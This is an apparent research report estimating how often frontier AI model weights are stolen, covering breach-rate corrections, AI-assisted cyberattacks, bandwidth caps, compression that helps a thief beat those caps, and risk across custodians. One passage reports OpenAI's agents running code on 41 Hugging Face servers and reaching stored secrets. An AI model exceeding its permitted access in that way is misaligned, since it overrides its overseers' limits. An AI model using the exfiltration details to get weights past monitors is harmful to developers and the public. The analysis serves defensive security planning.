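recorded rate = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that someone detects the theft × chance that the theft then becomes public

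Multiplying the first two factors gives the true theft rate, and the last two determine how much of it outsiders can see. A serious attempt is an operation against the asset itself by someone with a realistic chance of taking it, so automated scans and bulk phishing emails don't count.

### An invented agency and company

| | Agency | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 1 |
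| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 10% |
| **True thefts per year** | **0.2** | **0.1** |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of disclosure after detection | 50% | 25% |
| **Recorded thefts per year** | **0.08** | **0.01** |

The agency loses twice as many assets as the company, though the public record shows eight times as many. But each attempt to break into the agency is only one-fifth as likely to succeed.

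The recorded rate predicts what a breach database will contain and is of little use for anything else. An insurer, for example, can use the true rate to predict which of the two institutions will lose more assets next year if nothing changes. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a way to compare their defences, and it matters most to someone deciding where to put an asset that attackers will pursue wherever it goes.

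Even then, the chance per attempt isn't enough to tell where an asset is safer. Suppose the company gives its asset to the agency and keeps no copy. If the attackers who follow the asset make one attempt a year, its risk falls from 0.1 thefts a year to 0.02. But the agency also faces ten attempts a year from other intruders. If all ten could reach the asset, its risk would rise to 0.22 (11 × 0.02), about double what it was at the company. The move lowers the risk only if fewer than four of those ten attempts could reach the asset.

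Dividing a recorded rate by the last two factors gives the true rate. The recorded rate was 0.05 a year both for thefts of NSA and CIA hacking tools and for thefts by outsiders from Google and Microsoft. If 40 percent of thefts from the agencies became public, as in the invented example, but only 10 percent of thefts from the companies did, the true rates would be 0.125 a year for the agencies and 0.5 for the companies. Nobody knows the real percentages, so equal recorded rates are weak evidence of equal security.

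The same correction makes a clean record weaker evidence of a low theft rate. If the public hears of only a quarter of thefts, the four AI developers' 18 custodian-years without a known theft provide only as much evidence as 4.5 custodian-years in which every theft would be known. The upper bound on each developer's rate rises from 0.17 to 0.67 a year.

### Attempts and who makes them

Custodians rarely publish the attacks they fought off, and they don't know about all of them. AI companies can now see some of these failures, because an attacker who uses their models leaves a trace of failed attempts as well as successful ones. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group tried to get into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government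 agencies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases", according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). If that number was three, about 10 percent of the attempts succeeded. Most of the targets were probably guarding something less closely than a developer guards its weights.

Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, are another source of evidence. They know every attempt they made, including those that nobody noticed. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in 2026 red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained control of the network accounts at two operators of critical infrastructure, and that only one operator detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two exercises are a tiny sample. If the true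 chance of success were only 22 percent, both would still succeed about one time in twenty. Results from many such exercises would be better evidence about a custodian than its history of thefts, but custodians seldom publish them.

The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on who is attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank faces nine attempts a year by criminals, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and one attempt by a state, with a 20 percent chance. A ministry's security halves both chances, to 1 and 10 percent, but it faces one criminal attempt and nine state attempts. On average, the bank loses 0.38 assets a year and the ministry 0.91. The ministry looks less secure because 9.1 percent of attempts against it succeed, compared with 3.8 percent for the bank. If each faced five attempts of each kind, the bank would lose 1.1 assets a year on average and the ministry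 0.55.

An analyst should therefore estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds separately for each of RAND's attacker grades, and compare custodians within each grade. The data are rarely good enough for this, but even a rough division between criminals and states avoids the worst error. Attackers also choose targets partly by how likely an attack is to succeed. A custodian that faces few attempts may have defences that deter attackers, or may hold nothing they want.

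### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best regular data on detection come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches for the victims. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intruders who installed BRICKSTORM malware on devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, such as network gateways, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found these intrusions they could no longer tell how the intruder got in or what systems the intruder had reached.

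Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outside party told them in 34 percent, according to Fixed Intel, a security news site. In the remaining 14 percent, victims presumably heard from the attackers, for example through a ransom note.

These figures make detection look better than it is because they exclude intrusions that nobody found. The median also depends on the mix of cases. It was 146 days in 2015, and part of the improvement since then probably comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to get paid. A spy who copies model weights has no reason to reveal the theft, so the 122-day figure is the better guide.

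Detection time matters more when outgoing data is limited. Without a limit, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte file within hours, so finding the intruder after 14 days would be no more useful than after 122. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, an intruder who started copying on the first day would have about 1.3 terabytes, two-thirds of the file, after 122 days. A custodian with this limit and average detection time might therefore stop the theft, but probably would not stop a BRICKSTORM intruder.

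Detection also depends on what the thief does with the stolen material. The thefts of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA, including Vault 7, became known because someone published the tools. The agencies' rate of 0.05 therefore reflects thefts by people who wanted publicity. The thieves most likely to want frontier weights are rival states and companies, which would not want their thefts known.

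### Who has to disclose a theft

Since December 2023, companies listed on a US stock exchange have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company makes that decision itself, and the attorney general can allow a delay on national security grounds. The theft of its weights would almost certainly be material for a company whose main product is one model, but a company of Google's size could argue that it was not. Privately held developers have no such duty to investors.

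Other rules mostly concern personal data. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but a weights file isn't personal information under these laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but it covers theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, but to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public.

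US agencies must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days, and Cyentia Institute found that the public sector's disclosure duties typically exceed those of companies. But when a theft is from a classified network, the notification can be classified too, so an agency could comply fully with the law without the public learning of the theft.

In the invented example, the agency's disclosure rate is twice the company's, which seems reasonable for lost laptops and misdirected letters. For weights, the gap might be small or reversed. A listed developer might have to announce a theft within days, while a laboratory on a classified network could keep one secret for decades. An analyst who corrects for disclosure should therefore use disclosure rates for the theft of secrets, not for incidents in general.

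### Thefts that surfaced years later

Some thefts become public only after a leak, a defection or a change of owner, and these cases give an idea of how long a secret loss can stay secret:

- The telecoms company Nortel discovered in 2004 that hackers, apparently based in China, had been using its executives' passwords since at least 2000. The public learned of it from a newspaper in 2012, three years after the company had filed for bankruptcy.
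- Hackers reached Microsoft's internal database of unfixed software flaws in 2013. Microsoft acknowledged at the time that some computers had been infected but didn't mention the database. Reuters reported it in 2017, citing former employees.
- Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years. The public learned of it in 1999 from the notes of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had defected in 1992.
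- Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents in 1981 and 1982. They described a Soviet programme to steal Western technology on a scale that its victims had not suspected.

Microsoft's flaw database arguably counts as a prized asset, because each entry was a way into customers' computers. If it is included, outsiders stole prized assets from Google and Microsoft three times in 40 custodian-years, and the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.075 thefts per custodian-year.

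Late discovery makes recent years look safer than they were. If two-fifths of the thefts that ever become public do so within two years, two known thefts from the last two years imply about five that will eventually become public (2 ÷ 0.4). Insurers make the same kind of correction for accidents that customers haven't yet reported. The bias is largest for new kinds of custodian. AI developers have held valuable private weights only since about 2020, whereas some older thefts from other institutions came to light when Soviet archives opened half a century later.

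### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Comparing two lists of thefts can give an estimate of how many thefts are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch another batch. If 30 percent of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about 30 percent of all the fish.

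Suppose that a journalist's list has 20 thefts, a security firm's list has 15, and six thefts are on both. The firm found 6 of the journalist's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all thefts, its 15 cases imply a total of 50. In general:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists together contain 29 different thefts (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 are missing from both.

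The formula assumes that the lists are independent, that every theft has some chance of getting onto each list, and that the analyst can recognise the same theft on both. Secrecy undermines all three assumptions:

- Famous thefts get onto every list, and compilers copy from one another. If the overlap were 12 instead of 6 for that reason, the estimate would be 25 thefts instead of 50, only two more than the 23 on the lists.
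- A classified list and a public one tend to contain different thefts by design. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.
- A theft that nobody noticed can't be on any list compiled from victims. If there were 50 such thefts on top of the 50 in the example, the estimate would still be 50.
- Security firms usually remove victims' names, so an analyst may count one theft as two.

The third problem is the most serious for model weights. More lists of the same kind don't help with it, but a list compiled by the thieves would. Suppose a defector brings out a file of 40 thefts by one agency, and the victims had noticed ten of them. If the file is a fair sample, victims detected about 25 percent of that agency's thefts. Mitrokhin's notes and the Soviet cables that exposed Klaus Fuchs are sources of this sort. Such sources are rare and usually decades old, so they are evidence of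 how well custodians detected Soviet spies, not of how well they detect hackers now.

### AI and the rate of future attacks

Almost all the thefts behind the earlier rates happened before attackers had capable AI. Even in 2025, Kutscher did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches, most of which still came from ordinary human and systemic failures, but the evidence from late 2026 is different.

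On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had each broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. Specialists spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, which has stronger controls than the institute's earlier network, a small and weakly defended one that a model first beat in April. It also has no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 at a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

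RAND grades attackers on the assumption that skill is expensive. Its second grade, OC2, is one broadly capable person with up to $10,000. That budget would pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. If a model can supply the expertise, an attacker's budget and headcount no longer indicate much about what the attacker can do. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

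The test was easier than a real theft in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the models didn't have to avoid detection because no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The twelve successes were also all on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on others.

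Tests on real software suggest that the best-protected targets can still withstand AI attackers. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that required finding new flaws in real systems. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A custodian at RAND's SL4 or SL5 would presumably resemble the Elite targets more than Zero Energy, but few custodians are known to be at those levels.

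*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running AI agents through publicly available hacking software, often with cheap downloadable models. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

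These attacks were mostly opportunistic, but some of the cases in Anthropic's report were closer to asset theft. A hacker whose methods matched Russian state espionage took the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent days working out its design. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen potential new software flaws in a month. In a breach linked to ShinyHunters, the group that allegedly took the FBI's staff list, the attackers went from one stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Few security teams could respond within three hours, and the median detection time is 14 days.

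Of the four factors, AI most clearly increases the number of attempts. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Zero Energy suggests the chance of success per attempt is rising too, at least for targets below the top category. Detection may have become easier for now, because the agents are noisy.

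Access to capable models is also spreading. The AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best private ones at hacking tasks in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the larger jumps that private models made after February. If they do, anyone will be able to run a model as capable as the one that beat Zero Energy by around 2027, with no company watching for misuse.

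### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that AI can act as a "friendly attacker", write and test fixes, and sort through more security alerts than people can read. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies fund, so he has reason to emphasise the benefits. But the Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, did patch more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

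The optimistic case is that if defenders search long enough, attackers should have few flaws left to find, because fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. Defenders also get some of the best models first, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both given selected security teams early access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Among institutions that hold weights, this probably favours AI developers, who can use their own unreleased models.

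A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers often exploit the flaw first. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting the average flaw seven days before a fix was available. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can tolerate some failures from an agent, but a defender whose agent shuts down the wrong server causes an outage. Meserole himself expects small organisations with thin defences to be hit hardest, because automation makes them worth attacking. That description fits many outside evaluators better than it fits Google.

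The table starts from the recorded rate of 0.05 thefts a year and changes the first two factors by invented amounts to show how much the balance matters.

| Scenario | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Thefts per year | Annual chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rate continues | ×1 | ×1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| More attempts | ×3 | ×1 | 0.15 | 14% |
| More attempts, and attackers gain more | ×3 | ×1.5 | 0.225 | 20% |
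| More attempts, but defenders gain more | ×3 | ×0.5 | 0.075 | 7% |
| More attempts, and defenders gain much more | ×3 | ×0.2 | 0.03 | 3% |

If attempts triple, defenders have to cut the chance that each attempt succeeds by two-thirds to keep the theft rate where it was. A custodian that halves that chance has greatly improved its defenses but will still lose assets more often than before.

Past rates are probably a better guide for isolated networks than for connected ones, because remote attackers played little part in the known losses from isolated networks. AI might still help an outsider plant malicious code in software that staff later bring in, or help a foreign service choose whom to recruit. But most of the 2026 evidence concerns intruders who came in over the internet, so an analyst should raise the rate more for a cloud provider or a developer that serves the public than for an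 isolated laboratory.

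## Applying the rates to model weights and choosing custodians

The rates in earlier sections describe source code, hacking tools, cryptographic keys and chip designs. Model weights are much larger than any of these, which makes them harder to steal. But they are also in constant use, developers copy them to many sites, and rival states want them, which makes theft more likely. An analyst has to adjust for these differences before applying a rate to any custodian.

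### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send a file over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection. With eight bits in a byte and 86,400 seconds in a day, that gives:

days = 92.6 × size in terabytes ÷ speed in megabits per second

Transferring a 2-terabyte file takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second and 1.9 days at 100. Dean expected the weights of leading models to reach 8 terabytes by December 2026, which would take 74 days to transfer at the lower speed.

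A cap on outgoing data gives a custodian time to notice a theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the same chance p of noticing the thief each day, so a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. Mandiant's median detection times suggest that p is about 4.8 percent a day for all intrusions (14 days) and 0.6 percent for espionage (122 days).

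A thief can also compress the file. Developers usually store each weight in 8 or 16 bits, but Brown and colleagues cut this to 1.15 bits in a small public model. They then gave the compressed model extra training, using roughly 0.01 percent as much text as the original training had. It scored only 1.6 percent lower than the original on a general-knowledge test. This extra training is too expensive for a company to repeat every time it runs a model, but a thief has to do it only once. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but they tested only small models, so a frontier model might not recover as well.

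Compressing a 2-terabyte file from 8 bits per weight to 1.15 would shrink it to about 290 gigabytes. The table shows the thief's chance of finishing the theft before anyone notices.

| File sent | Cap (megabits per second) | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 14-day median | Chance of finishing unnoticed, 122-day median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 100 | 1.9 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 terabytes | 10 | 18.5 | 40% | 90% |
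| 2 terabytes | 1 | 185 | 0.01% | 35% |
| 290 gigabytes | 10 | 2.7 | 88% | 98% |
| 290 gigabytes | 1 | 27 | 27% | 86% |

A cap of 10 megabits per second does little against a patient spy, and compression removes most of the benefit of a cap of 1 megabit per second. The real chances of theft could be higher, because Mandiant's medians leave out intrusions that nobody found, or lower, because copying at full speed for weeks is more conspicuous than ordinary spying. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a system that can block outgoing traffic when its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic hopes to make its caps low enough that an intruder would struggle to get the weights out even after taking over much of its network.

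Legitimate traffic limits how low the cap can go. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the whole 2-terabyte model. A laboratory with 1,000 users sends out 30 megabytes a day, and copying out the model at that rate would take about 180 years. If the laboratory's AI agents wrote a hundred times as much text, it would take 1.8 years, or about three months if the model were compressed. A cap therefore protects a copy with few users far better than one that serves the public, whoever holds it.

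Developers could tighten the cap on data leaving a busy service by compressing its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text is usually easier to compress than weights, and that a thief can't take more than the total data that leaves a site. It suggests letting the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres, calls for a cap built into the hardware, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. The draft acknowledges that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

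Caps on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the CIA lost its hacking tools from a network without effective controls on removable drives. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights, and the draft standard requires two for critical operations on the most sensitive models. As the caps get tighter, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from insiders.

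### Constant use and interest from states

A reserve copy of a model can stay offline, like a certificate authority's root key. The authorities' breach rate of about 0.001 a year might be a reasonable estimate for such a copy, but it would be far too low for copies that serve customers.

Better processors could make copies of the weights that are in use safer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for chips that decrypt weights only internally and deny the host computer access. It finds that current chips fall short. For example, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attack.

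The historical rates already reflect state interest, since state-backed groups committed most of the outside thefts from technology companies. It is unclear whether weights will attract more effort than source code did. Dean reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024, in which 78 percent agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. If "most likely" means a chance above 50 percent over about five years, the rate for all US companies together is at least 0.14 thefts a year. Divided among four leading developers, that is about 0.03 each, slightly below the 0.05 for outside thefts from Google and Microsoft. The closeness of the two rates is mildly reassuring, but people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

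### What each extra copy costs

The formula for compromised insiders, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent holders loses the weights in a year. The table uses 5 percent for p, each holder's annual chance of losing them.

| Holders | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |

When holders have different chances of theft, the analyst multiplies their chances of avoiding it and subtracts the result from 1 to get the chance that at least one copy is stolen. For a developer at 5 percent and a laboratory at 1 percent, that chance is about 6 percent. An extra holder therefore adds nearly its full risk, however well the others protect their copies.

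Holders that share suppliers don't have independent risks of theft. Suppose three holders each still have a 5 percent chance of theft, but about 2 points of that come from one supplier whose failure would expose all three. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 14 percent to about 11, because one shared risk has replaced three separate ones. If the supplier instead adds a new shared risk of 2 percent on top of each holder's 5 percent, the total rises to 16 percent.

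Using different suppliers helps when an attacker has to defeat all of them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires any network link between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. If each device had an independent 2 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.04 percent, compared with 2 percent for two identical devices, which would share any flaw. Giving three holders three different brands doesn't help in this way, because a thief can attack whichever brand is weakest.

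Watermarks like the one in Mistral's leaked model could give analysts a reliable way to tell which custodian a leak came from, which the public record lacks. Brown and colleagues tested three defences and found that watermarks required few resources and were reasonably robust.

### Access without a copy

The table compares five ways to let another organisation use or test a model.

| Arrangement | Adds a holder? | What can still leak |
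|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy on the recipient's machines | Yes | The whole file |
| Sealed hardware at the recipient's site, with the developer holding the keys | Only if the seal fails | The model's answers, or the whole file if someone breaks the hardware |
| Recipient's staff work on the developer's machines | No | Whatever the staff learn or carry out |
| Account on the developer's service | No | Answers that rivals can use for distillation, and some details of the model |
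| Short answers passed through a weaker model | No | Very little |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that all applications reach a model through a narrow interface, but warns that an attacker can gradually use it to work out approximate weights or architectural details. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have already recovered a model's exact final layer this way, a much smaller loss than the theft of the full weights. Distillation is the more practical threat. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but that rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent.

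An intruder inside the developer's network could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, and checking users' identities. On a public service, these measures slow a hidden theft and leave evidence of it.

Sealed hardware would suit a classified laboratory best, because an isolated network can't reach the developer's public service. The technology isn't ready, but experts give it high priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important areas of work.

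### A range for each kind of custodian

The table gives a starting rate for each kind of custodian, taken from its nearest comparison group, and multiplies it by a low and a high factor. The factors are illustrative judgements, so the results are not confidence intervals. Each result is the annual chance that a custodian holding a frontier model's weights loses them.

| Custodian | Nearest comparison and starting rate | Reasons to go higher | Reasons to go lower | Factors | Annual chance | Confidence |
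|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Outside thefts from Google and Microsoft, 0.05 | Young security teams, many staff with access, AI-assisted attacks | File size, caps on outgoing data, no known theft | 0.6 to 4.5 | 3–20% | Low |
| Cloud provider | The same, 0.05 | Many customers, old systems, several models in one place | Custom security hardware, encryption with keys held by the developer | 0.4 to 4 | 2–18% | Low, and providers differ |
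| Government agency, ordinary network | Major incidents at US agencies, 0.11 | Weak audits, slow detection, known interest from states | Most major incidents aren't thefts of a prized asset | 0.5 to 3 | 5–28% | Low |
| Government agency, classified network | Thefts of NSA and CIA hacking tools, 0.05 | Thefts that stay secret, insiders | Isolation, few users, file size | 0.1 to 2 | 0.5–10% | Low |
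| Outside evaluator | Assumed group of 20 technology firms, 0.015, and early cryptocurrency exchanges, 0.20 | Small budgets, automated attacks | Few staff, short periods of custody | 1 and 1.5 | 1–26% | Very low |

The factors for AI companies are the lowest and highest in the previous section's scenarios for AI-assisted attacks. An analyst who gives more weight to July's intrusion at Hugging Face would choose a factor near the top of that range. In that incident, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

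For classified networks, the low factor assumes that isolation, drive controls and the size of the weights would stop nine in ten thefts like those in which the agencies lost their tools. The high factor assumes that half of all thefts never became public. The evaluator's range is so wide because there is almost no breach record to adjust. Its lower end is based on an invented denominator, and its upper end on businesses very unlike a testing laboratory.

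All five ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show whether a company or a government is the safer holder. The clearest difference is between an agency's ordinary network and its classified one, though even those ranges overlap between 5 and 10 percent. "Government custody" is therefore too vague to assess without knowing which network would hold the weights.

Most proposals would add a holder, as the o3 deal with Los Alamos did. If the developer's chance of a breach is 10 percent and the laboratory's is 2 percent, the chance that at least one is breached is about 12 percent. Adding an evaluator with a 10 percent chance raises the total to about 21 percent.

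A government might offer the developer help with security in exchange for a copy. In this example, the exchange lowers the total risk if the help cuts the developer's own chance of a breach from 10 percent to below about 8.2 percent. The laboratory's record then matters less than whether the help works. The developer can make a real transfer, deleting its own copy, if nobody outside needs to use the model, as with a retired model or a research model kept in reserve.

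### Should governments protect the weights?

Several groups argue that companies need state help but don't propose a state takeover. RAND took this view of SL5 in 2024, and judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year but hadn't yet fully done so. Nevo, the lead author, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly found that some of the strictest measures for protecting the techniques behind models might need government support and years of preparation.

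The draft standard is more specific about what the state could add. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It describes its five-tier system of staff vetting as the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, and lists as an open question whether that is enough. It also notes that government cooperation would give companies access to NSA-certified network encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than those a company can buy. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, so the draft also reflects what people inside the companies think they lack.

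Gekker and colleagues conclude that no company can handle state attackers alone. They recommend that governments share classified intelligence about threats and invest in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the team acknowledges that Irregular could profit from the paper's advice. All of these works rely on expert judgement rather than a comparison of breach rates with and without state help.

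Others want the government to lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that security against top states "will only be possible with government help". He cites an unnamed expert who thought that China, if it made theft its first priority, would probably get the weights even after a private crash programme on security, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own record is imperfect. He also mentions private trading firms that protect secrets an employee could explain in an hour. These firms are a useful counterexample, but they are weak evidence without a count of the firms that failed to protect their secrets.

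Gladstone AI, a US firm that advises on AI and national security, reached a similar view after more than 100 interviews. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), describes all the leading US laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese state. Insiders told Harris and Harris that leading models' weights were "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors". Nobody has confirmed this, and the report names no company, model or date.

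The public record can't rule out the insiders' claim. If the four leading developers had each lost weights once a year, there would have been about 18 thefts by now. Having no public cases would be reasonably likely only if fewer than about one theft in six became public. That is plausible for espionage by a state that wants no publicity. But any claim of secret theft could be defended the same way, so the insiders' account justifies widening the range but not accepting the claim as fact.

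Harris and Harris write that US data centres rely on Chinese-made parts that could contain hidden access, and that a government project built with the same parts would inherit the problem. Because custodians across the country share these suppliers, moving the weights from one to another doesn't remove the risk.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, would make theft harder. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money and probably the best government security. But it would be a more attractive target, so states might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. The government could also supply or require strong security at several separate companies.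 Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear.

A rough model shows what the answer depends on. Five developers with a rate of 0.05 each have 0.25 thefts a year between them. A single project has a lower rate than that if

(increase in attempts) × (change in the chance that an attempt succeeds) < 5

where both are relative to one of the original developers. If everyone who would have attacked the five now attacks the one, attempts rise fivefold, and the project comes out ahead only if it is harder to break into. If state help would have halved the success rate at all five companies anyway, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5. Nobody has measured either quantity.

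A merger doesn't reduce every kind of exposure. Five teams of 200 people together have the same chance of including at least one compromised person as one team of 1,000. At 0.2 percent per person, the low end of the range drawn from the Manhattan Project, that chance is 86 percent. In a second poll that Dean reports, ten people interested in AI security gave an average chance of 51 percent that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include a spy or someone under coercion, even if officials chose the researchers to avoid this. That is about 0.36 percent per person, though the participants may have had the same wartime history in mind.

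Forethought also argues that a single project is more likely to stop weights from spreading to many groups than to stop China from getting them. A harder target would keep out weaker attackers, but China has both the skill and a growing motive to try harder. The breach record fits this argument fairly well. Criminals took much of Nvidia's internal data, which a better-defended company could probably have prevented, whereas state groups eventually got into Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.

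Government agencies and technology companies had the same recorded breach rates, so the record does not support the general claim that governments are better custodians. It does support the narrower claim that an isolated network resists remote attack, whoever runs it.

The breach record can't show how an SL5 facility would perform against a state's top-priority operation, because nobody has built such a facility for AI. It also can't show how much state help would improve a company's security, because there is no set of comparable companies with and without that help. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is probably harmful overall, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power, which breach rates can't confirm or refute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralise but warns that a careless or insecure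 project could make national security worse than it is now.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of weight theft is in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional US company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's administrator account and extract an encryption key from the company's servers. They take about 4 percent of the model from each of 25 servers and finish within two hours. A traffic-monitoring AI system detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

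The scenario's date for the theft hasn't arrived, so that prediction can't be checked yet, but other parts of the forecast can. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), written by some of the original forecasters, estimated that progress on measurable quantities such as benchmark scores had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Applying the same slowdown to the 22 months between the forecast's publication and the theft would move the theft to early 2028. That is only a rough guide, because the pace of AI progress doesn't determine the timing of a spy operation.

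The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its US rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap at zero to two months. The scenario's Chinese company was about six months behind in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that US developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With several US companies close together, a thief has more than one target worth attacking, and the company with the weakest security matters most.

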